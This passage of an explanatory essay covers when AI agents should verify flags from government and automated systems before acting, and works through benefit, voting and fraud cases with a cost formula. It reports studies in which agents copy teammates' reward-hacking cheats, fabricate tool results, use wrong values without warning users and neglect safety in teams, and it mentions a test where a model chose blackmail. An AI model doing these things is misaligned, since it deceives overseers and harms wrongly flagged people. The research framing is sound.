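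Chaughule and colleagues also gave the judge identical evidence with different risk scores. Across 76 sets of evidence and four models, the verdict tended to follow the score. This is partly reasonable, because the evidence consisted of anonymous numerical features that the judge couldn't interpret, and stronger models decided correctly when the facts were explicit. But if the score is the only information a judge can use, its verdict can't confirm the score.

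Hiding the score from the judge didn't make the second opinion independent, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen the score and its choice of evidence reflected it. A designer would have to hide the score from that agent as well.

In a smaller test, the same researchers examined an intrusion detection system in which a detector flags suspicious computer activity and a language model writes a report on each flag. They gave the model 26 cases, of which 18 were harmless, and it described every one as an attack. It did so again when they removed the alarm wording and asked directly whether the activity was malicious. They used a small Llama model instead of the one the system's developers had chosen, so the original system may do better.

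### Wrong results from tools

An AI agent also receives claims from its tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools whose results they had altered. The agents searched the web to answer factual questions, summarised documents with help from a second AI model, and did arithmetic with a program that runs code. The researchers also counted how often agents used a wrong result on questions they could answer correctly without the tool, to separate overreliance from reasonable reliance.

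| Tool | Wrong result used | Wrong result used when the agent could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second AI model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Stronger models did somewhat better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still used the wrong search result about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly on their own, the rate was between 33% and 40%.

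The source of a number mattered a great deal in arithmetic. Six models used a wrong result 40% of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 2% of the time when a user supplied it. (The two situations also differed in whether the model had a tool available, so the source may not explain the whole gap.)

Agents often noticed a problem but still gave the wrong answer. Two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in at least 88% of the arithmetic runs they got wrong. Across search and arithmetic, agents that used a wrong result warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers.

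In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent handles a mistake made earlier in a pipeline. They took real e-commerce workflows, changed one intermediate value to something plausible but wrong, and let an agent continue from there. For instance, the records might list blockchain as an interest of a customer who watches local football. The agent could always get the right value by querying the original tool again.

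Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, agents completed 72–83% of tasks when they inherited the correct value and 28–40% when they inherited the wrong one. They noticed the error and tried to address it in only 21–34% of cases. Agents that noticed a problem succeeded 66% of the time if they queried the tool again and 39% if they didn't. But Zhang and colleagues designed the error to disappear on a second query, whereas the gap in Maria's travel record would have remained.

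Agents recognize explicit errors much more reliably than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and found that agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91% of cases, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Even the 59% overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 27% of cases when nothing was wrong. A false government match usually reaches an agent as a plausible wrong value, without an error message.

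Reminders to check have had modest effects. In Kraishan's trials, adding a line to the prompt made no difference to detection. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to verify conflicting results reduced the use of wrong arithmetic from 40% to 30% and of wrong search results from 75% to 70%. It caused almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to consider whether to trust each result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more queries, but completed only slightly more tasks.

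*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents warned about a suspect value still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect value, the rate fell to 1.7%. These agents avoided mistakes by declining to answer, so somebody still had to find the right value. In a benefits decision, though, leaving a case open while someone investigates may be much less harmful than acting on a false flag.

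Some frontier models look things up without special measures. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared seven models on data-analysis tasks with the same tools and instructions. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet and OpenAI's Astra used their tools in almost every run and based most answers on the results. GPT-5.5 answered without using any tool on 54% of tasks, although it was instructed to compute the answer from the data. Across the models, answers were right 44% of the time when the agent had looked at the data and 7% of the time when it hadn't. An agent that habitually consults sources at least has the means to check a flag, although it may not doubt the sources it consults.

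### Who checks when agents work in teams

A flag can also go unchecked because each agent in a team leaves the checking to another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical standards less well. Agents working on one part of a problem tended to overlook constraints on the whole.

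Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Agents could not meet both targets with the data provided, so they had to choose between safety and cost. In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

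| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

On average, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Records of the runs point to a possible reason, which is that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. After a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points, so by that calculation they account for 84% of the gap. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the behaviours directly.

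A second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, gave less clear results. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program, a role nobody had in the SAVE searches.

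### When a teammate's result says "accepted"

The label on a teammate's work can also be wrong. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The "accepted" label came from an automated check that had only run the faulty test. Agents treated the label as approval, and some cited it in their reasoning as grounds for copying the cheat.

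Correcting the record only partly reduced copying. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered it from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them a way to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked well if the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

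Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another group's experiment. Opus 5.5's result still shows that an agent can see a false "accepted" label, work out that the check behind it is faulty, and report the problem.

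### Weighing a reply by its author's name

An agent that delegates work, called an orchestrator, often has to choose between conflicting replies. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on tasks in which one of four helper agents gave risky advice. Even when another helper contradicted the advice, the orchestrator acted on it in 72% of cases on average. When the orchestrator had to consult all four helpers, a safer reply was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

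When the researchers swapped the labels showing which helpers belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky reply nearly three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three remedies they tested. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only if the software gave it enough evidence to do so.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) isolated the same tendency in 12 open-weight models. Each model answered a question after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even an arbitrary division into "Blue" and "Green" had an effect. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the difference.

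*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing names from the replies that models exchange, so that an agent weighs only the answers. That makes sense for brand names and group labels, but an agent that receives a flag needs some information about its source. For example, it needs to know whether a claim about someone's residence came from a payroll record or an airline booking, even if it shouldn't matter which company's model passed the claim on.

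### Why a second model's agreement proves little

Several studies have found that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model whether it agrees with a flag may not catch an error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors but be less useful for catching each other's.

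A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty such estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones, from 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591). At the forecasters' correlation of 0.77, estimates from two models carry about as much information as 1.13 independent ones.

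Majority voting is also unreliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

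In the earlier example of 18,900 flags, a second source with unrelated mistakes raised precision from 48% to 89%. Suppose instead that the second source is a model that shares many of the first system's errors, and that it supports 90% of the 9,000 true flags but also 60% of the 9,900 false ones. It passes 8,100 true flags and 5,940 false ones, so precision rises only to 58%. (The 60% is invented, since the right figure would depend on the two systems and the kind of case.)

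Models' errors may also overlap most on difficult cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which rules for a working credit agent a computer could check mechanically and which needed judgement. The models agreed when the answer was obvious, but they also made the same mistakes on the difficult cases. The sample was small (73 conditions, 24 of which needed judgement), so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

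A second model is more useful if it compares the claim with outside evidence. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents whose tools had failed recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs and confidently reported made-up results in 6–26%. The researchers added a monitor that was also a language model with many of the same weaknesses, but it checked the agents' work against the tools' actual outputs and told them what to correct. Recoveries increased and fabrications fell.

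## When an agent should confirm a flag before acting

An AI agent that receives a flag can act on it, ignore it or look for more evidence. Government offices and police faced the same choice.

| Case | What the flag showed | Known weakness | Available check | If the person didn't reply | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual pay that didn't fit declared income | A yearly total doesn't show when someone worked | Payslips or payroll dates | Software averaged the pay and raised a debt | Officials who had legal advice against averaging |
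| MiDAS | A claim that disagreed with an employer's report | Records don't show intent | Weekly wages and the claimant's explanation | The system found fraud | The agency's managers |
| Child Benefit | A flight out of the UK with no matching return | Cancelled trips and unrecorded returns | Payroll records | HMRC ended the payments it had suspended | Staff who planned the rollout |
| SAVE in Texas | A federal record that didn't confirm citizenship | Records often predate naturalisation | Driving-licence files | The county cancelled the registration | State and county election officials |
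| Face recognition | A face that resembled the culprit's | Lookalikes | Evidence of where the suspect was | Does not apply | Detectives, prosecutors and judges |

In each case, people began to treat a lead as a finding as it was passed along, although nobody had learned anything new about the person. The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data was only a starting point, and most of the police departments that arrested people on a match alone had policies against doing so.

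In the benefit and voting cases, the person flagged had to disprove the flag, and officials or software treated silence as confirmation. People approved many of the decisions, but they often saw only the flag.

The flags were wrong for different reasons in each case. Robodebt relied on a faulty inference, which anyone could have found by working through the example of one seasonal worker. SAVE used stale data, so officials needed a newer record for each voter. HMRC had missing data. Ferry and tunnel records supplied some of it, but no carrier records someone driving home across the Irish border. An agent therefore has to choose a check that suits the likely error before it can decide whether the check is worth making.

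### Comparing a check with acting at once

Six quantities go into the decision:

- **p** is the flag's precision.
- **B** is the benefit of acting on a true flag.
- **H** is the harm of acting on a false one.
- **c** is the cost of checking one flag.
- **s** is the share of true flags that the check confirms.
- **k** is the share of false flags that the check also confirms.

B and H are measured relative to not acting, which has a value of zero. Acting on every flag is worth an average of pB − (1 − p)H per flag. Checking first and acting only on confirmed flags is worth an average of psB − (1 − p)kH − c per flag.

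If the agent would otherwise act, it should check when

(1 − p)(1 − k)H > p(1 − s)B + c

The left side is the harm that the check prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the check fails to confirm a true flag, plus the time and resources that checking takes.

If the agent would otherwise hold back, it should check when

psB > (1 − p)kH + c

Here the check has to find enough true flags to pay for itself and for the false flags that it lets through.

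Suppose an agent receives 1,000 flags, of which half are right. Acting is worth 1,000 if the flag is true and does 800 of harm if it is false. A check costs 20 and confirms 95% of true flags. The table compares a good check, which confirms 30% of false flags, with a weak one that confirms 95% of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Act on every flag | Good check (k = 0.3) | Weak check (k = 0.95) |
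|---|---|---|---|
| True flags acted on | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| False flags acted on | 500 | 150 | 475 |
| Benefit | 500,000 | 475,000 | 475,000 |
| Harm | 400,000 | 120,000 | 380,000 |
| Cost of checking | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Net value | 100,000 | 335,000 | 75,000 |
| Gain per flag from checking | | 235 | −25 |

The weak check behaves like a second model that shares the first system's errors. It discards 25 true flags and 25 false ones, so the agent pays 20,000 for a slightly smaller batch with the same proportion of true flags. Before subtracting its cost, a check is worth at most (s − k) × BH/(B + H) per flag, however reliable the flags are. This limit is 289 for the good check and zero for the weak one.

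With the good check, checking is best when precision is between about 22% and 89%. The agent should ignore the flag below that range and act at once above it. Medicine has used similar thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only between them.

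### The same flag at different stakes

Whether an agent should confirm first also depends on what it is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a customer's address that is 60 days old. The agent can reasonably post routine printed documents there, but it should confirm the address before it sends something valuable, even though the address is equally reliable in both cases.

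Wang and colleagues proved that, with an imperfect but affordable check, rising stakes move the best decision from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The worked example follows this pattern if only the harm changes:

| Harm of a wrong action (H) | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 129 | Act without checking |
| About 129 to 3,033 | Check, and act if the check confirms the flag |
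| Above about 3,033 | Hold back, or find a better check |

The good check confirms 475 true flags and 150 false ones, so 24% of confirmed flags are wrong. If acting on a false flag does enough harm, the agent shouldn't act even on a confirmed flag. The check then can't change the decision, so it isn't worth paying for.

The researchers also built a system that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In one test they kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. The system checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss group, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64% of cases.

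### Silence as a check

Writing to the flagged person is also a check. If an office treats silence as confirmation, s and k are the shares of correctly and wrongly flagged people, respectively, who don't reply.

Ohio's voter rolls provide unusually good figures. The state sent a return card to people who had generally not voted for two years, and removed them if they neither replied nor voted for another four years. Breyer (2018), dissenting from the US Supreme Court's ruling on the process in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute*, reported that Ohio sent about 1.5 million cards in 2012. About 60,000 people replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not, but more than a million didn't reply.

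Breyer argued that this silence proved essentially nothing. Only about 4% of Americans leave their county each year, but about 13% of Ohio's voters didn't reply. That comparison is a little unfair to Ohio, because people could have moved at any time in the two or more years since they last voted.

In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the court upheld the process. According to Justia, the majority called the claim that silence is worthless a "dubious empirical conclusion" that conflicted with Congress's judgment.

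The replies allow a rough test of this disagreement. If half of the 1.5 million had moved, then so had about 57% of those who didn't reply. If only a fifth had moved, the figure is about 20%. Either way, not replying barely changes the odds that a person had moved, so Breyer was close to right about the card. The four further years of not voting add some evidence of a move, since a single vote would have kept a person on the rolls. But people who stay put often don't vote either. About 59% of Ohio's registered voters didn't vote in 2014.

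A letter can still be worth sending. If half had moved, 92% of the people who had moved and 69% of those who hadn't would not have replied. With those values and the other numbers from the worked example, writing first gains about 65 per flag, all of it from people who reply. An agent should therefore record silence as "asked, no reply", not as a confirmed flag. It can then look for other evidence or try another way of reaching the person.

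Other channels can fail too. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC began its pilot by inviting claimants to telephone interviews, but dropped the interviews because few people attended. When HMRC restarted the scheme in 2026, it followed up with calls and texts to offer help and check whether people understood the letters.

### Delay and irreversible harm

If a check takes time, acting afterward may bring less benefit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) models this with an agent that can answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, but receives only a fraction of the full reward for a correct answer after a lookup. If that fraction is 80% and the agent would be right 70% of the time from memory, a lookup is worthwhile only if it makes the agent right more than 87.5% of the time.

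Multiplying B by the share of the benefit that remains after the delay makes the same adjustment for flags. In the worked example, the good check is still better than acting immediately unless the delay destroys about half of the benefit. An agent that says there's no time to check is therefore claiming that B falls quickly, and it should have some evidence for that.

Irreversible harm raises H. When an office can correct a mistake, H includes only what the person suffers before the correction and any harm that remains after it. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but people had still gone weeks without the money. No correction can give back months spent in jail. An agent that waits can usually still act later, but it can't undo an irreversible action.

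An agent can often take the reversible part of an action first, such as holding a payment without cancelling it or locking an account without deleting it. But a hold is reversible only if someone is responsible for lifting it and does so promptly. If an agent places thousands of holds in minutes and only three people review them, the holds will last so long that they are, in practice, much closer to cancellations.

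### Batches that share one error

The formula treats each flag separately, but many flags can be wrong for the same reason. If an agent thinks a batch of 10,000 flags has a precision of 50%, it may expect about 5,000 scattered mistakes, or it may think there is an even chance that the rule behind all 10,000 is wrong. The expected harm is the same, but a shared error takes far less work to find because checking a few cases can test the whole batch.

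A random sample of twenty cases, checked properly, has about a one in a million chance of missing an error that affects half the batch, and about a 12% chance of missing one that affects a tenth. It could easily miss an error confined to a small group, like HMRC's travellers in Northern Ireland, so the agent should sample such groups separately.

Once a check reveals a shared cause, the agent should hold every flag with that cause, not just correct the case it checked. The Robodebt department didn't hold the other flags when it lost tribunal cases. It paused the online system in January 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that it did so to improve some recipients' experience of the system. The department didn't use the pause to settle whether averaging was valid.

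Large batches can also make each mistake more harmful, since thousands of wrongly flagged people have to compete for the same helpline. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about its first rollout.

### When nobody knows the precision

An agent seldom knows p exactly, but a rough estimate is usually enough. In the worked example, checking is the best choice at any precision from 22% to 89%. If 25 of the first 50 flags turn out to be right, the true precision probably lies between 36% and 64%, well inside that range. Until the agent has an estimate, it should check every case in a small trial batch. It also has to wait for the slow cases before estimating precision, because early replies can come mostly from people the system flagged by mistake.

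The results of a trial improve later decisions as well as those in the batch. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether AI models take this into account. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners over three rounds, and calculated the best choice at each point. In one scenario, the model could book the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one of them. Booking both was slightly cheaper in the first round, but the model then learned only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, which reduced the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose to book both routes.

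### When to ask a person

An agent can also pass a flag to a person, which makes sense if that person can find out something the agent can't. A caseworker may be able to phone an employer or may have legal access to a file. The cost of the check then includes the caseworker's time, and s and k depend on what the caseworker can find. If the caseworker sees only the flag, k will be close to s and the referral will achieve little.

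Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied similar reasoning to questions that agents ask their users. Their agent asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the user's effort in answering. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and it did particularly well when interruptions were burdensome. However, these users already knew what they wanted, while someone reviewing a fraud flag often has to find the answer first.

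### A benefit suspension

The first Child Benefit rollout gives real values for some of the formula's terms. About 39% of the matches HMRC had decided by April 2026 involved ineligible families, and the payroll check cleared 38% of the wrong matches, so p is 0.39 and k is 0.62. HMRC's savings estimate implies that B is about £6,300. HMRC hasn't published the other values, so this example assumes that a check costs £15 and mistakenly clears 2% of ineligible families.

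On those assumptions, checking payroll records before suspending payments is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension does more than about £280 of harm. Staff time accounts for about £65 of that. The rest comes from the few ineligible families the check wrongly clears, because each might keep receiving money for years. If HMRC ran the match again every year, a missed case would cost about £1,400 and the threshold would fall to about £110.

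A one-child family loses £117 a month during a suspension, and if the suspension was a mistake, the family and HMRC both spend time correcting it. The harm from a mistaken suspension easily reaches a threshold of £110. Whether it reaches £280 depends on how long the suspension lasts and whether the family has savings.

Next, HMRC has to decide whether to give notice or suspend payments at once. About half of the families left after the payroll check were ineligible, so waiting a month costs an average of £59 per case in payments to people who shouldn't get them. If 80% of eligible families reply within the month and avoid a suspension, giving notice is worthwhile when a suspension would do more than about £150 of harm to an eligible family, or £75 if HMRC later recovers half of the overpayments.

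The argument for notice is therefore more evenly balanced than it might seem if money is the only consideration. It is strongest for poor families, who may miss a rent payment or have to borrow.

### A payment-fraud alert

Suppose a bank's software flags a £400 transfer, and 10% of such flags are correct. Blocking a fraudulent transfer saves £400, while blocking a genuine one costs the customer £30 in trouble. Blocking every flagged transfer therefore saves a net £13 per flag on average.

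The bank could instead hold the transfer and ask the customer about it, which costs 50p. It would count the alert as confirmed if the customer denies making the transfer or doesn't answer. If this catches 90% of frauds and stops 10% of genuine transfers, it is worth about £33 per alert, much better than blocking every flagged transfer. The delay doesn't help the thief, because the bank holds the money while it waits.

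But some fraudsters persuade customers to make the transfer themselves. A customer who believes the story will tell the bank that everything is fine, so asking might catch only 30% of these frauds. The value of the check then drops to about £9, which is worse than blocking every transfer. Here the bank needs evidence that the fraudster can't influence through the customer, such as other complaints about the receiving account. (The figures for this alert are invented, as are those for the next one.)

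### A security alert

An agent that protects a company's network receives an alert that someone has taken over an employee's account and is copying files. Such alerts are right 30% of the time. If the attack is real, locking the account prevents £10,000 of damage if done immediately, but only £6,000 if done half an hour later. Locking out an innocent employee costs £500 if it lasts all day and £50 if it lasts half an hour. A half-hour check costs £20 and confirms 95% of real attacks, but also 10% of false alerts.

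| Response | Average value per alert |
|---|---|
| Check for half an hour, then lock if confirmed | £1,655 |
| Lock immediately and don't check | £2,650 |
| Lock immediately, check, and unlock if the alert is not confirmed | about £2,760 |

The agent should act first and check afterwards, since B falls quickly and a short lock does little harm. The same reasoning wouldn't justify wiping the employee's laptop. It also doesn't transfer easily to Child Benefit, where each week of delay costs the government £27.05 if a one-child family is ineligible, but an eligible family may depend on the money.

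### Does every check need another check?

One objection to verification is that it never ends. If a flag needs checking because systems make mistakes, the source used for the check can be wrong too, and so can the source used to check that one.

An agent can use the formula to decide when to stop checking. Suppose the agent in the worked example can make several checks as good as the first one, and their errors are unrelated.

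| Checks passed | Precision of the flag | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 235 |
| 1 | 76% | 76 |
| 2 | 91% | −15 |

The agent should act after two checks, although about 9% of the flags that pass both will be wrong. It needs only enough evidence to justify the particular action. If the checks share an error, the agent should stop checking even sooner, because each repeat adds less evidence.

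Current models sometimes buy unnecessary tests and skip worthwhile ones. Chu and Huang included 32 cases in which buying a test was a mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the test in eight of the 42 cases where buying it was worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, made the best choice at every stage in 97% of the scenarios.

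Giving models the exact probabilities corrected some mistakes but introduced others. It may be safer to have ordinary software do the arithmetic and have the model help estimate the inputs.

### Gridlock

Checking everything can also bring work to a halt. Wang and colleagues tested agents, some with out-of-date memories, on tasks in a simulated set of apps.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks |
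|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19% | 0 |
| Always check | 11% | 6% | 5.6 |
| Check according to the stakes | 28% | 8% | 2.1 |

Checking everything prevented most of the harmful actions but also most of the useful work. The selective policy was nearly as safe and completed more than twice as many tasks, though still fewer than an agent that never checked. A simpler selective policy, which chose its checks in advance, completed slightly more tasks (30.5%) with slightly more harm.

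The time and money a check takes also depend on who or what does it. *Not Self-Decidable* points out that code can compare two dates in microseconds, while a model takes seconds and costs money. Using a model for simple comparisons wastes a little time and money on each one, but using code for a question of judgement can be much worse. For example, a program that only looks for a mention of a conflict of interest will silently approve every disclosure that contains one, without anyone having assessed whether the conflict matters.

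### The privacy cost of more records

Verifying a flag usually means looking at more information about someone who may have done nothing wrong. Some parents told reporters that HMRC's demands for evidence, such as bank statements and medical records, were intrusive and distressing. HMRC has since looked at credit reference data as another way to target its enquiries, according to the National Audit Office.

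The loss of privacy belongs in c and should affect which check an agent chooses. To find out whether a parent still works in Britain, an agent could ask the payroll system for a yes or no, without seeing the salary or the employer's name. It should ask only about people who are already flagged and shouldn't keep the answer for other purposes.

A good check can also protect privacy. The payroll check used records HMRC already held, so running it first would have spared thousands of families from sending in more sensitive documents. A record's usefulness doesn't give an agent a legal right to it. Without that right, the agent has to ask the person, refer the case to someone with access, or hold off on acting.

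### Harms that are hard to price

Someone has to choose a value for H, and for some harms any number looks arbitrary. An economist can estimate what a family loses when a payment arrives a month late, but the harm from a false record of fraud, a lost vote or six months in jail is much harder to quantify.

The office that sets the estimate of harm may also benefit from a low one. HMRC expected eligible parents to face only a small administrative burden, and Michigan's agency collected the penalties that its own system imposed. Wang and colleagues warn that a mistaken estimate can shift the threshold for acting without anyone noticing, and recommend that organisations document and audit any estimate they set by hand.

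Their system therefore has a second safeguard, a limit on the probability of serious harm that applies however large the expected benefit. With a limit of 10%, the agent in the worked example could act only on a flag that had passed two checks, because 24% of the flags that pass one check are wrong.

For some actions, a fixed rule is better still. Under the 1988 US matching law, an agency must confirm the facts, tell the person and wait before ending their benefit. It doesn't have to estimate the harm of ending it. Detroit's police likewise can't arrest someone on a face match alone, however good they think the match is. Such rules will sometimes require a pointless check, and they can delay action against people who are cheating. But they don't depend on a guess about H by the office that wants to act, and an outsider can tell whether someone has followed them.

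An organisation could combine the two approaches by listing actions that always need independent confirmation. The list might include ending a benefit, recording a finding of fraud, cancelling a voter's registration and requesting an arrest. For emergencies, the organisation could allow a short, reversible hold while the agent checks. The agent would use the formula for everything else, such as deciding whether to confirm an address before posting a parcel.

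## Training agents to verify in proportion to the stakes

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models, Claude and GPT, to behave. Both give fairly clear rules for instructions that reach a model through tools or other agents. Their guidance is looser on whether to believe factual claims that arrive the same way, such as another system's flag.

### The developers' written guidance

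*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) classes search results, documents and reports from subordinate agents as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands, and use good judgment about whether to believe them. For example, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

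A government database fits neither example well. The Home Office's travel data came from an established system that was working as designed, and nothing in Maria's record would have looked like a fault.

Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude "cannot always verify claims independently" and may not know the innocent explanation for something suspicious, so it prefers that Claude raise concerns, ask questions or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone. That passage is about an agent that suspects its own operator of fraud, but the reasoning applies equally well when an agent suspects a benefit claimant. Anthropic adds that Claude doesn't have to be "the line of defense against every possible error". An agent can rely on that if it knows somebody else will check, but each office in the SAVE searches could also have assumed that it didn't have to catch every error.

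More specific advice may follow. In announcing the constitution, Anthropic listed tool integrations among the subjects on which it might give Claude supplementary guidelines.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise gives tool outputs "no authority by default". This rule protects an agent from a command hidden in a web page, but a false flag can do harm without containing a command. The operator has already told the agent to suspend the payments of people who have moved abroad, so an agent that trusts the flag will suspend the payments of someone who hasn't moved.

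Under OpenAI's rules, models should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and prefer steps that are easy to undo and cause little disruption to users or others. If a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them. By the same logic, an agent should hold a payment before it cancels a claim.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one of the new examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed. The agent therefore checks the one change a fraudster would need without interrupting routine payments.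 But the user may have seen only the same forged invoice, so her answer is independent evidence only if she gets the details some other way, such as by phoning the supplier on a number she already had.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the revision moved the section on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of changed bank details may be one of these, since such changes are a well-known sign of fraud. A harder example would be a flag from a system that is right 80% of the time, where the only good check takes a week.

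### Practice as well as principles

A developer can train a model on such principles directly. Anthropic's researchers, investigating why Claude 4 had chosen blackmail in a test scenario, describe training on documents that discuss values at length. They argue that documents can show careful thinking about principles in a way that conversations can't easily match. Training on similar documents about Robodebt or MiDAS might teach a model why unchecked flags are dangerous, but it would give the model little practice in deciding which flags to check.

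Reinforcement learning can provide the practice. A model attempts many cases, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment for flags could work like this:

1. The software invents a person and sets a hidden truth, such as whether a parent lives in Britain.
2. It generates several records from that truth, such as flights, wages and a school register, and gives each its own kinds of error.
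3. An upstream system flags some of the people. Its precision varies from batch to batch, and the agent can see how a sample of its earlier flags turned out.
4. The agent can look up a separate source for a fee, place a hold, write to the person, refer the case to a caseworker, take the adverse action or close the case. Some of the simulated people don't answer letters, including some who are eligible.
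5. When the case ends, the software compares the outcome with the hidden truth and gives the agent a score.

The stakes should vary as well, so that the same flag leads to a reminder letter in one case and the end of someone's benefit in another. Otherwise the agent could do well by learning how reliable each system is and ignoring how its action would affect the person.

### The reward and what happens if its weights are wrong

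A simple score for each case is

R = B·T − H·F − c·n − d·w

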